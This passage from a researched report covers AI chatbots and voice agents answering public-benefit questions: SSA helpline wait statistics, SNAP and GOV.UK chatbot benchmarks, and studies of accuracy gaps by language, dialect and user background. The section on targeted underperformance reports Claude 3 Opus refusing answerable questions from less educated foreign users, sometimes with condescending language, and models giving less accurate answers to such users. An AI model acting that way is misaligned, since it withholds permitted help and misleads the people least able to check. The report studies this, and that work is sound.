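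The gap between the published average wait and the actual one comes almost entirely from counting callbacks as zero wait. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who held, for an average of 59 minutes, and returned 23.8 million calls. Counting the returned calls as zero minutes gives an overall average of about 17 minutes, close to the published figure. Using the real callback times gives about 1 hour 35 minutes.

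All three measures rose in the winter, when a new law affecting over 3 million beneficiaries brought a surge of calls, and then fell sharply:

| Month | Average speed of answer | Average wait on hold | Average wait for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 min | 51 min | 1 h 49 min |
| January 2025 | 30 min | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 32 min |
| September 2025 | 7 min | 19 min | 1 h 2 min |

In its response to the audit, the Social Security Administration (2025) still did not distinguish clearly between them when it described the fall from 30 minutes to 7 as a fall in "average wait time".

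These averages also leave out people who never got through. About 25 million of the year's 94 million calls ended without service. Some callers hung up or got a busy message. Others missed their callback, which the system attempts three times, or never got one because the agency cancels callbacks still pending at the end of the day. Another 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system between May and September 2025 before completing a task or getting a response.

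The voice agent's contribution to the improvement is hard to isolate because the agency also began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the helpline in July 2025. The average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Auditors credited both the new platform and the staff changes, but they did not examine how the reassignments affected service in the field offices.

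The number of calls that automation handled is also doubtful for part of the year. The audit reports an average of almost 2.9 million a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. Until April 2025, the agency counted every automated response as a call, so a caller who asked two questions was counted twice. The agency's figures imply about 3.5 million calls a month from October to April and 2 million afterwards. The winter surge may explain some of that difference, but the annual total is probably too high.

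Even an accurate count of "handled" calls does not measure how many people got what they needed. The agency would apparently count a caller as served if she heard an answer about the wrong programme and hung up, because she had received a response.

### Waiting times in 2026

The average speed of answer has continued to fall. It was 8.4 minutes from October 2025 to April 2026, according to the table sent to Senator Collins, and 0.6 minutes in July, according to a Social Security Administration press release (2026). The average for all of fiscal year 2026 was 5.6 minutes, and the agency reported no busy signals in the last six months (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). Calls to field offices took longer to answer, averaging 13.9 minutes from October to April.

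None of these documents includes the wait for a callback or the average time on hold. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers in 2025 that publishing long waits might discourage people from calling. A rough calculation still suggests that the improvement is real, although callbacks could be slow. If 72% of the callers who reached an employee did so by callback, as in fiscal year 2025, then those who held in July 2026 waited about two minutes on average. The same assumption gives an average of about 20 minutes for the full year, compared with 59 the year before.

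Fewer calls now seem to fail, but many still do. From October to April the helpline received 48.3 million calls and served 36.0 million callers, so about 12 million calls apparently ended without service. ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that critics attribute the gains partly to temporary staff transfers, which may shift delays elsewhere. The agency's performance report sets targets for how quickly it answers calls (6 minutes in 2026 and 3 in 2027), but none for the accuracy of the answers it gives by phone.

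### Results by language, age and disability

The audit, the performance report, the table for Senator Collins and the 2026 press release do not break down the voice agent's accuracy, abandoned calls or wrong answers by callers' language, age or disability, and they give no overall rate of wrong answers. The agency keeps a public inventory of its AI uses, linked from its *Super intelligence at Social Security*, and may have unreleased test results.

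These figures therefore do not show whether callers with a Vietnamese accent or aphasia are more likely than other callers to get a wrong answer or give up. The studies of speech recognition make a gap likely, but they do not show how large it is on this line.

The agency told the auditors that it routinely reads transcripts of calls with employees and with the automated system. A reviewer can tell from a transcript that the agent answered the wrong question, but may miss a misheard word. If the software wrote "SSDI" when the caller said "SSI", the agent's reply about disability insurance would look correct to a reviewer who did not listen to the recording.

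### Mistakes by employees

A caller who reaches an employee may also be harmed by a mistake. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026) examined payments that the agency issues in special situations, such as when someone in dire need has not received a monthly benefit. In fiscal year 2023, employees made errors in about 27,000 of 71,000 such payments. The auditors estimated that about 8,100 errors led to $12 million in improper payments and about 10,500 people received a benefit statement with the wrong total.

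This figure shows that employees can make mistakes, but it covers one difficult class of payments, which they process partly by hand, and it does not measure how well they answer questions on the phone. The nearest evidence on that is a survey after the call, in which 87% of respondents in fiscal year 2025 said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency does not offer this survey to callers who deal only with the automated system. It collects their feedback through its website, which people who phone because they struggle with websites are unlikely to use.

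## Chatbots answering questions about food assistance

The Social Security Administration's telephone agent chooses from 74 prepared answers. A chatbot built on a language model writes a new answer each time, so it can respond to almost any question, but it can also state a rule that does not exist. Food assistance is a hard subject for such a chatbot because SNAP's income limits, work requirements and renewal dates vary by state, and a law passed in July 2025 made the biggest changes to the programme since the 1990s. People also ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about food assistance, whether or not their state offers its own chatbot.

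*Public Benefits Bench*, first published in June 2026, measures how well general-purpose language models handle SNAP questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, built it with support from the Center for Civic Futures, which funds experiments with technology in public services. The benchmark contains 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, ranging from a first question about eligibility to a dispute over an overpayment. For each scenario, SNAP policy experts approved a list of what a reliable answer should include, with about seven items on average.

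The published scores come from only 230 of the scenarios, which the company chose at random. A model's score is the share of the experts' criteria that it met, so a model could score 60% even if most of its answers were only partly right. A model can miss a criterion by leaving out information or by getting it wrong.

Each scenario starts with a short question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana. The client knows further details, such as the size of the bonus, but doesn't give them at first. The researchers tested 12 models in four conditions, with or without web search and with or without a conversation after the first reply. GPT-5.5 played the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. The average scores were:

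| | One reply | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1% with both search and conversation. By October 12 the company had added newer models, and Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%. Newer models did not always score higher; for example, GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, below the older GPT-5.5 at 60.9%.

Claude Opus 4.7's grades matched those of SNAP experts on 80.6% of the 124 criteria the researchers compared. The model was too strict on 15 criteria and too lenient on seven, so the true scores may be a few points higher.

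### Why conversation helped more than search

Conversation raised the average score by about 24.5 percentage points, while search alone raised it by 4.5. This is probably because the answer to a SNAP question usually depends on facts about the household, which people leave out when they first ask. A search can find Indiana's rule on bonuses, but not the size of a client's bonus. Vals AI compares the conversation to the eligibility interview, which SNAP administrators regard as the best way to prevent errors.

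Search sometimes lowered scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.2% in conversation without search and 53.8% with it. More searching did not reliably raise scores. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1%.

However, conversation may help real claimants less. The sample conversation that Vals AI published contains no questions from the model. The model wrote a long answer, and the simulated client replied with five detailed questions, including what counts as account activity and how a notice would arrive. The client's instructions had listed some of the points a good answer should cover, including the notice period, which a real claimant may not know to ask about.

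### Where the models failed

Vals AI's experts found that models struggled with local procedures, such as how to replace a lost benefit card or rebook a missed interview. Offices often do not publish these details, and a missed interview can end in a procedural denial. But local variation does not explain the overall pattern very well. Models averaged 59.9% on questions about interviews and 60.3% on questions about benefit cards, both slightly above the overall average. The median score was also similar in states where counties or districts run SNAP (57.9%) and in states that run it centrally (59.9%).

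The 2025 law caused other failures by changing both SNAP's work requirements and its rules on which immigrants are eligible. Models averaged 59.6% on work requirements but 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status. Vals AI suspects that the work requirements attracted more public discussion, which gave the models more text to learn from. But only six of the 230 scenarios concerned citizenship or immigration status, so one or two unusually hard questions could also explain the lower score. The company acknowledges that it needs more scenarios on this topic.

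The evidence is stronger for questions that combine several rules, because the samples are larger. Models averaged 54.8% on 43 questions about income and 55.1% on 22 about household composition. A self-employed parent may need to know which business costs reduce her countable income, which relatives belong to her SNAP household and what the state's limit is for a household that size. A mistake about any of these can produce the wrong answer.

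Chatbots were already giving incomplete answers about benefits in 2024, when Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on questions about SNAP and Medicaid. Depending on the type of question, the answers scored 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5 for relevance but only 2.0 to 3.1 for completeness. They were least up to date when the question gave a specific income and asked whether it was low enough to qualify.

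Vals AI describes no scenarios in languages other than English and gives no results by language. Its scores therefore do not show whether a model would answer the same question as well in Spanish or Vietnamese, or ask useful follow-up questions of someone who writes in broken English.

### How a wrong answer can cost a household its benefit

The sample conversation concerns how long SNAP money stays on a card after a case closes in Missouri. Federal rules let each state choose whether to remove unused money after 274 days without a purchase or refund, or to remove what is left of each deposit 274 days after paying it, however often the household uses the card. According to the scenario, Missouri uses the second method.

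Suppose a mother in Missouri finds a better-paid job in the summer of 2026, and her SNAP case closes while she still has $150 from a deposit on May 10. She asks a chatbot whether the money will expire. If the chatbot applies the other method, it will tell her that any purchase restarts the expiration period. She saves the money for the winter and buys a carton of milk in December to keep the account active. Around February 8, 2027, the state removes the rest, and she cannot get it back. The state must give 30 days' notice, but probably by mail, which won't help her if she has moved or cannot read the letter.

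The model in the published conversation avoided this mistake. Missouri's policy memos are behind a password, so the model could not find out which method the state uses. Its answer included that caveat and advised the client to spend each deposit within nine months. This advice would have saved the mother's money, but the answer met only three of the five criteria. An answer that applied the wrong method might not have scored much lower. Vals AI wants to classify future questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do, which would make the scores more useful to an agency.

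### The Open Data Institute test

A wrong answer can also stop someone from applying. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives an example about Guardian's Allowance, a British payment for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B generated two false claims: that a carer qualified only if the child had died, and that anyone who received other benefits for the child was ineligible.

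The example comes from *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and its collaborators. The full collection contains more than 22,000 questions about UK government services, but the study tested seven models on 7,355 of them and four ChatGPT models on only 500. A language model wrote the questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of the government's website, GOV.UK, in a style that imitated posts on forums such as Reddit.

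The researchers used software to split each answer into separate claims and compare them with the facts in the expected answer. Precision is the share of the claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expected answer contains eight facts and the model makes ten claims, of which six are supported, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is about 0.67. When the researchers gave the models no sample answers to imitate, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Median scores were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, so the typical answer was good, but a minority were bad enough to pull the averages down. Users have no easy way to tell whether the answer they received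 is one of the bad ones.

The models declined to answer at most 1.6% of the questions. Every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so a model with all of the site's information would never have needed to decline. But these models also answered when they lacked the information, and a claimant who reads a fluent false statement has no reason to look elsewhere, as they would after reading "I'm not sure".

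Many replies were also very long. Claude 4.5 Haiku's contained about 17 more claims on average than the expected answers, which makes the important point harder to find, especially for someone reading in a second language. Replies with so many extra claims scored surprisingly well, and the small model that graded them may have been too lenient, although the researchers found that its grades agreed well with human ones in a sample. All the questions were in English, and Majithia and colleagues leave other languages to future work.

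### What state agencies offer

Researchers at Rutgers University reviewed the SNAP websites of the 50 states and six territories for New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites’ Chatbot Services* (2024) and found chatbots on 11 of them. All 11 worked in English, and four (in Florida, Kansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts) also worked in Spanish. Only Montana's could screen a user for eligibility, according to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information.

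Chatbots that offered Spanish varied in how well they handled it. Some gave equally good answers in English and Spanish. Others did not distinguish "when" from "how" in a Spanish question, or picked out the word "SNAP" and offered links to pages in English. One did not recognise even "SNAP". A Spanish speaker asking when her payment would arrive could be sent to a general page about the programme that she couldn't read.

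The count is now two years old and probably too low. Maryland has since used Anthropic's Claude in a bilingual chatbot for SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit for children, as WCBC Radio's *Maryland Creates Landmark AI Partnership* (2025) reports. Anthropic says the state also plans a Claude assistant to help residents apply for SNAP, Medicaid and other benefits. New Jersey's SNAP website still had no chatbot for residents in August 2026, when the Rutgers researchers released a longer report. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey’s Public Services* (2026) found that other states' chatbots often struggled with detailed eligibility questions and performed inconsistently in Spanish.

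### Answering from official documents

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Working Toward an Equitable Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* (2025) describes a prototype the Rutgers team built for New Jersey that answers in English, Spanish and some other languages. The researchers split the text of the state's SNAP website into short passages. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passage and sends it with the question to an OpenAI model, which writes a reply in the user's language at an eighth-grade reading level. The user can trace each answer back to the website.

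This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model the current rule, so it does not have to rely on what it learned in training. The researchers tested the prototype for accuracy, readability and consistency between English and Spanish, but their announcement of the 2026 report gives no scores.

The method works only if the software finds the right passage. People ask about "food stamps" or "daycare", but official documents say "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program" or "Child Care and Development Fund". Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, measured the effect using 25 questions, each written in both official language and plain English, and 51 passages on federal benefit rules. A standard keyword search ranked a correct passage among its top five results for all 25 official versions but only 11 of the plain ones. The official versions shared 63% of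 their main words with the right passage, compared with 11% for the plain versions.

Adding a short list of translations, such as "food stamps" to "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program", raised successful plain searches from 11 to 20. Sapru calls this an upper bound, because the same process produced both the questions and the list. All three search methods in the study matched words. Many newer systems search by meaning, which should narrow the gap, but the study did not test them. A keyword search would probably do even worse with a Spanish question and an English rulebook, since the two share hardly any words. That may be why some of the Spanish chatbots in the Rutgers audit fell back on "SNAP".

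The documents also have to contain the answer. Molin's website, SNAP Screener, has a separate chatbot for each state to avoid mixing up the states' rules. Molin attributes most of the differences in quality between the chatbots to the state handbooks. A chatbot that Missouri built for itself could use the policy memos that the model in Vals AI's test was unable to open.

### A chatbot in public use

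The British government has released a chatbot of this kind, GOV.UK Chat, to the public. It runs on Claude models and answers only from guidance on GOV.UK, though it covers much more than benefits. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and tested it in two pilots with more than 10,000 users. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question.

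In the first pilot, the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how a user phrased a question. The developers then let it ask for clarification, as the models in Vals AI's conversation tests could. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those replies, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

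The chatbot launched publicly in May 2026. More than 7,800 people had used it by then, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it was performing as well as in the pilot. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested it on common tax questions that month and found lower accuracy, though in a small sample. The question closest to benefits in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating bills. The chatbot replied that they did not. Repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so someone with a pension of £33,000 and £3,000 of other income could have to repay it. The reply then suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried or weak reader might stop at the first line.

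GDS does not give accuracy figures for the chatbot by users' language or disability. Some users may have trouble checking its answers against the guidance. Computer Weekly reported that people who navigate Android phones with an external keyboard, as some disabled people do, could not select individual links in the chatbot's replies.

### When the alternative is no answer

Supporters of chatbots can reply that many people now get no answer. Waits on state SNAP phone lines routinely exceed an hour, according to Vals AI. KTVU's *Farmworkers and Spanish-speaking SNAP recipients struggle with immigration and language barriers* reports that some Spanish-speaking recipients never received a notice when SNAP payments were cut during a government shutdown. A community organiser told the station that such information often goes out by email, which some of these recipients do not have.

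People who do reach a human adviser may also get a wrong answer. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) found that non-profit caseworkers without a chatbot averaged 49% on deliberately difficult SNAP questions, while a chatbot built for caseworkers scored 85%. The questions were multiple-choice, so these figures are not comparable with Vals AI's.

This reply partly counters Vals AI's advice that states should steer residents away from general-purpose chatbots and towards trusted sources. The company did not test caseworkers on its scenarios, so its results cannot show that a chatbot is worse than the help people get now. The advice also assumes that residents can reach a trusted source. Some of the most accurate models are slow, so speed doesn't settle whether residents should use chatbots. Claude Opus 5 averaged 30 minutes per question, not counting the client's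 turns, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% in under three and a half minutes.

A wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Someone who is wrongly told that she does not qualify may give up, while someone who cannot get through may apply anyway, and the state must then assess her case. The risk is small for questions about how to check a card balance and much larger for questions about whether a person's income is too high. Similarly, participants in focus groups run by APHSA (2025) generally thought a chatbot could help with very simple SNAP cases but did not trust it with complicated ones. Some thought it might offer more dignified service.

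The reply is strongest for people who speak little English, because they have the fewest other sources of help. But the accuracy of chatbots in their languages is the least well measured. An agency could limit the harm by having its chatbot answer simple questions and pass the rest to an employee who speaks the user's language. GOV.UK Chat could not yet transfer users to a person in March 2026, though GDS was working on it.

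## The same question asked in another language or another kind of English

Vals AI and the Open Data Institute scored chatbots on questions in English. A paired test can show how much worse a chatbot does for other users. The tester gives the chatbot two versions of the same request that differ only in language, dialect or what they reveal about the user. Both versions have the same correct answer, so a gap in accuracy cannot come from one group asking harder questions.

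### How to read a paired test

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, ran a simple version. They took 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, translated them from Persian into English, and put both versions to four models in October 2025. Each pair of answers could turn out in four ways: right in both languages, wrong in both, right only in English, or right only in Persian. Only the last two affect the gap:

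gap = (right only in English − right only in Persian) / number of pairs

Grok 4 answered 48 questions correctly only in English and 37 only in Persian, a gap of 11 out of 433, or 2.5 percentage points. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 28% of the time, so the gap may well be due to chance. The gaps for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were smaller, between −0.2 and 1.4 points.

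Each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. These differences went in both directions about equally often, so they had little effect on the averages. Some probably had nothing to do with language, because a model can also change its answer when someone asks the same question twice. The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not separate the two causes.

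This is good news for Persian speakers, but it is limited because the formulas were identical in both versions and the models may have searched the web. A question about household income depends much more on ordinary words.

### Understanding sentences and recalling facts

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested a more basic skill. They gave three models and native speakers of 12 languages short scenarios, each with a question. One scenario was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. The table shows estimated accuracy in six of the languages:

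| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Russian | 97% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

In Spanish, the models came close to native speakers, and GPT-4o's score was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. None of the three models did best in English. In Japanese, they did little better than someone guessing yes or no. All three models are now old, and the sentences were deliberately tricky, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how current chatbots perform.

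Models also score nearly as well in Spanish as in English on other tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* shows Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each scoring about 98% as high in Spanish as in English. In Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 95 in English and 93 on average across languages.

The picture is worse for languages with less written material. In *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared English with 13 other languages, not including Spanish, on roughly 80 models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used one set of questions that needed no local knowledge and another about each region's own history, law and customs. To compare sets of unequal difficulty, they used a standard model from educational testing:

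chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Translating a question doesn't change its difficulty, but a model's ability can differ by language. On the culture-neutral questions, estimated ability was higher in English than in each of the 13 other languages, by an average of 0.79. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in English, the average gap lowers that chance to about 64%. The chance would be about 73% in French, where the gap was 0.37, and 54% for Telugu and Nepali, where the gap averaged 1.22.

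Many of the 80 models are small, and the leading commercial ones had some of the narrowest gaps. The researchers also did not let the models reason before answering, which may be why they found a gap for Persian while Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, who let their models reason, found almost none.

The leading commercial models answered most of the regional questions better in the local language than in English. After the researchers subtracted the general advantage of English, the local language had the advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Models seem to retrieve knowledge more easily in the language people mostly use to write about it. The rules of an American benefit programme are local knowledge too, and most of the text about them is in English. Someone who asks about SNAP in Bengali may therefore be disadvantaged both by the model's weaker Bengali and by the scarcity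 of Bengali text about SNAP, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this case.

Their questions were multiple-choice, but people who ask a chatbot for advice get free-text answers. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small and medium-sized models 20 everyday advice questions in six languages. Another language model graded the answers. Every model did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

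The grader might have preferred English, so the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English scored higher even when the grader read them in Hindi. This suggests that the Hindi answers really were worse.

### Election questions in Spanish

The closest large test suggests that Spanish speakers get worse answers about public services than English speakers, even if Spanish scores are near the ceiling on general tests. The test, by the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covered voting, whose rules, like SNAP's, vary by state, change often and contain many deadlines and exceptions.

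*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, such as how to register or vote by mail. The other five each contained a false or misleading claim, for instance about voting by noncitizens. The models could search the web.

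On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. Most of the gap came from Spanish answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The question "Can I vote by mail?" received a complete answer only 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less often than in English.

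In a benefits case, omissions like these could lead to a procedural denial. An applicant who is told that she must submit proof of income, but not by when, may lose her benefit even though the answer she received was true.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than −20 points |
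| Grok 4.3 | 66% | −10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | −14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | more than −20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than −20 points |

Gemini nearly matched GPT-5.5 in English but fell well behind it in Spanish, so an agency that compared the two only in English would miss a large difference. The figures for individual models are less certain than the average. The researchers asked each question once, and each model answered only 150 ordinary questions per language, so chance could explain a gap as small as GPT-5.5's. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 16-point gap across all six models. ISD also chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, which probably made the questions harder than usual.

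The language gap nearly disappeared when questions contained a false claim. The models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists have published many fact-checks of well-known election rumours, and the models may have drawn on them. A state's procedure for correcting a signature gets much less coverage, and its procedure for rebooking a SNAP interview probably gets even less. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that models may do worse on civic processes that are less visible than elections.

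Models may do worse in Spanish partly because they look things up less often. On the questions with false claims, about 3% of English answers linked to no source, compared with one in six Spanish answers. Of the unsourced answers to ordinary questions, a third were complete overall, but fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. ISD reports that de la Fuente also pointed to a shortage of Spanish sources.

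Both of these problems look fixable. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by October 20 ChatGPT was using, "across languages", voting information that the non-profit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. ISD ran its test before that date, so its figures may understate how well ChatGPT now handles such questions in Spanish.

Accuracy has probably improved in both languages since the previous presidential election. In a test by the news organisations Proof News and Factchequeado, more than half of the Spanish election answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones (Fortune, 2024). The two studies used different questions and definitions of an error, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

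### Less fluent English

Many people with limited English proficiency will write to a chatbot in English anyway, because the form or letter in front of them is in English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined how this disadvantages them. They took requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. The translations varied in five features, each on a four-point scale: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The resulting collection, FABLE, has 190,911 versions. The researchers tested 34 openly available models on a sample of 5,000.

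The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. The FABLE requests were all writing tasks, including personal letters and editing, so the problem matters most for someone who wants help with a document. For example, a claimant who asks for a letter to appeal against a denial might get one that is spelled correctly but argues the case in a muddled way.

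Another language model then graded the overall quality of the replies on a five-point scale. One extra point of fluency in a single feature was associated with 0.04 to 0.14 extra points of quality, with the largest differences for content and mechanics. Moving from the lowest fluency level to the highest would therefore add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times as large.

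The effect of content is the hardest to interpret. A request that scores low on content gives fewer relevant details, so even a fair assistant would write a worse letter from it. The grader was given a good translation of the original request, so it could mark a reply down for missing something that the weak version never made clear. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so some meaning may have been lost. The grader's scores also agreed only moderately with human ones. FABLE is better evidence that fluency affects the reply than of how large the effect would be for real claimants, whose mistakes may differ from those a model generates.

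### African American English

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested whether models understand the dialect's grammar. The models had to spot five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews, including the habitual "be" and double negatives such as "I ain't doing nothing wrong". Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it could reason first, scoring up to 0.91 on a scale that combines precision and recall. Without reasoning it scored at most 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored at most 0.65. Both often reported features that were not there.

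When the researchers had the models continue the conversations, the replies used much less of the dialect than the real speakers had. A benefits agency need not see this as a fault. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which speakers of the dialect liked a chatbot less the more it used the dialect's features. Imitation also carries risks. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) found that three models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans when asked to write in the dialect.

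An agency needs to know whether its chatbot answers questions correctly in a dialect, not just whether it recognises the dialect's grammar. De Timmerman and colleagues describe a 2025 test that comes closer to measuring this. It compared how models did on standard reasoning problems and on the same problems rewritten in African American English. The models did worse on the rewritten problems, and the drop was considerably larger when people had done the rewriting than when software had inserted dialect features by rule. An agency that tests its chatbot on machine-made dialect may therefore underestimate the gap.

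### Who the user seems to be

A chatbot's answers can also depend on details about the person asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The test used 1,000 questions from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions, and the researchers also asked every question without a biography as a control.

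On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. The drop was largest for non-native speakers with little education. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users could have been due to chance.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the control. The other two models showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experiences in a "small village". It had answered some of the same questions for other users, so it was withholding information it could provide. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

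These results show what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to the chatbots that agencies use now. The models date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since, though rerunning the test on a current model would be inexpensive. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some were caricatures. Few people describe their background before asking a science question, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations or has access to a claimant's file may have much the same information.

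Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations rather than invented biographies. They took 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, age and ethnicity were on record, and added the same question to the end of each, as if the user had asked it next. One set of questions covered 50 US government benefits, with one question for each benefit in which the person was eligible and one in which they were not. They then measured how strongly two openly available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, leaned towards "yes".

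Both models were less likely to give the answer "eligible" to women and non-binary people than to men, even though gender did not affect the correct answer. Kearney and colleagues tested whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. A model that answered "no" to women more often would make more errors about eligible women and fewer about ineligible ones, so its overall accuracy might not change, but the wrong answers could still discourage eligible women from applying.

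The gender difference was small, however. For benefits, the researchers plotted gender effects well under 0.1 on the log-odds scale, and a shift of 0.1 would lower a 50% chance of "yes" to about 47.5%. It is also unclear what the models were reacting to, because some users may have stated their gender outright, and men and women may have talked about different subjects. The researchers added the same question to different conversations, so the comparison is looser than a strict paired test.

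### Why the gaps arise

The most obvious cause is a shortage of training text, though it cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues sorted their 13 languages into four levels by how much digital material exists in each, and the disadvantage relative to English shrank steadily as the level rose (a correlation of 0.84). But in Moskvina and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan and 59% in Japanese, even though Catalan has far fewer speakers. All three models did better in languages that resemble Spanish, which suggests that a small language can benefit from text in a larger related language.

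A language's writing system also affects how well a model performs. Models process text in pieces called tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a script that is rare in the training text may be split into several, leaving the model to infer the meaning from pieces that are more numerous and less familiar. Moskvina and colleagues found that the number of people who speak a language made much more difference for languages in non-Latin scripts. They also cite a study of 26 languages in which the languages' ranking changed when researchers gave the models equal amounts of text instead of equal numbers of tokens.

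Some researchers think that models handle other languages partly by translating them into English internally, which would add a step where errors could occur. The evidence is mixed. Moskvina and colleagues point out that one supporting study, on GPT-3.5, relied heavily on data generated by that model. If everything passed through English, one would also expect English to rank first in their own test, but it never did.

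None of these causes explains why a model would treat two users differently when both write in English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their beliefs, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Training that discourages misleading answers might also teach a model to refuse when a user seems unlikely to understand. The researchers did not test either idea.

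This requires the model to infer something about the user, and Kearney and colleagues cite earlier work in which models inferred an author's age and gender from text alone. An agency can leave a claimant's schooling or country of birth out of the chatbot's instructions when the rule does not depend on them, but the chatbot still has to read the claimant's own sentences.

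## Machine translation of benefit forms and notices
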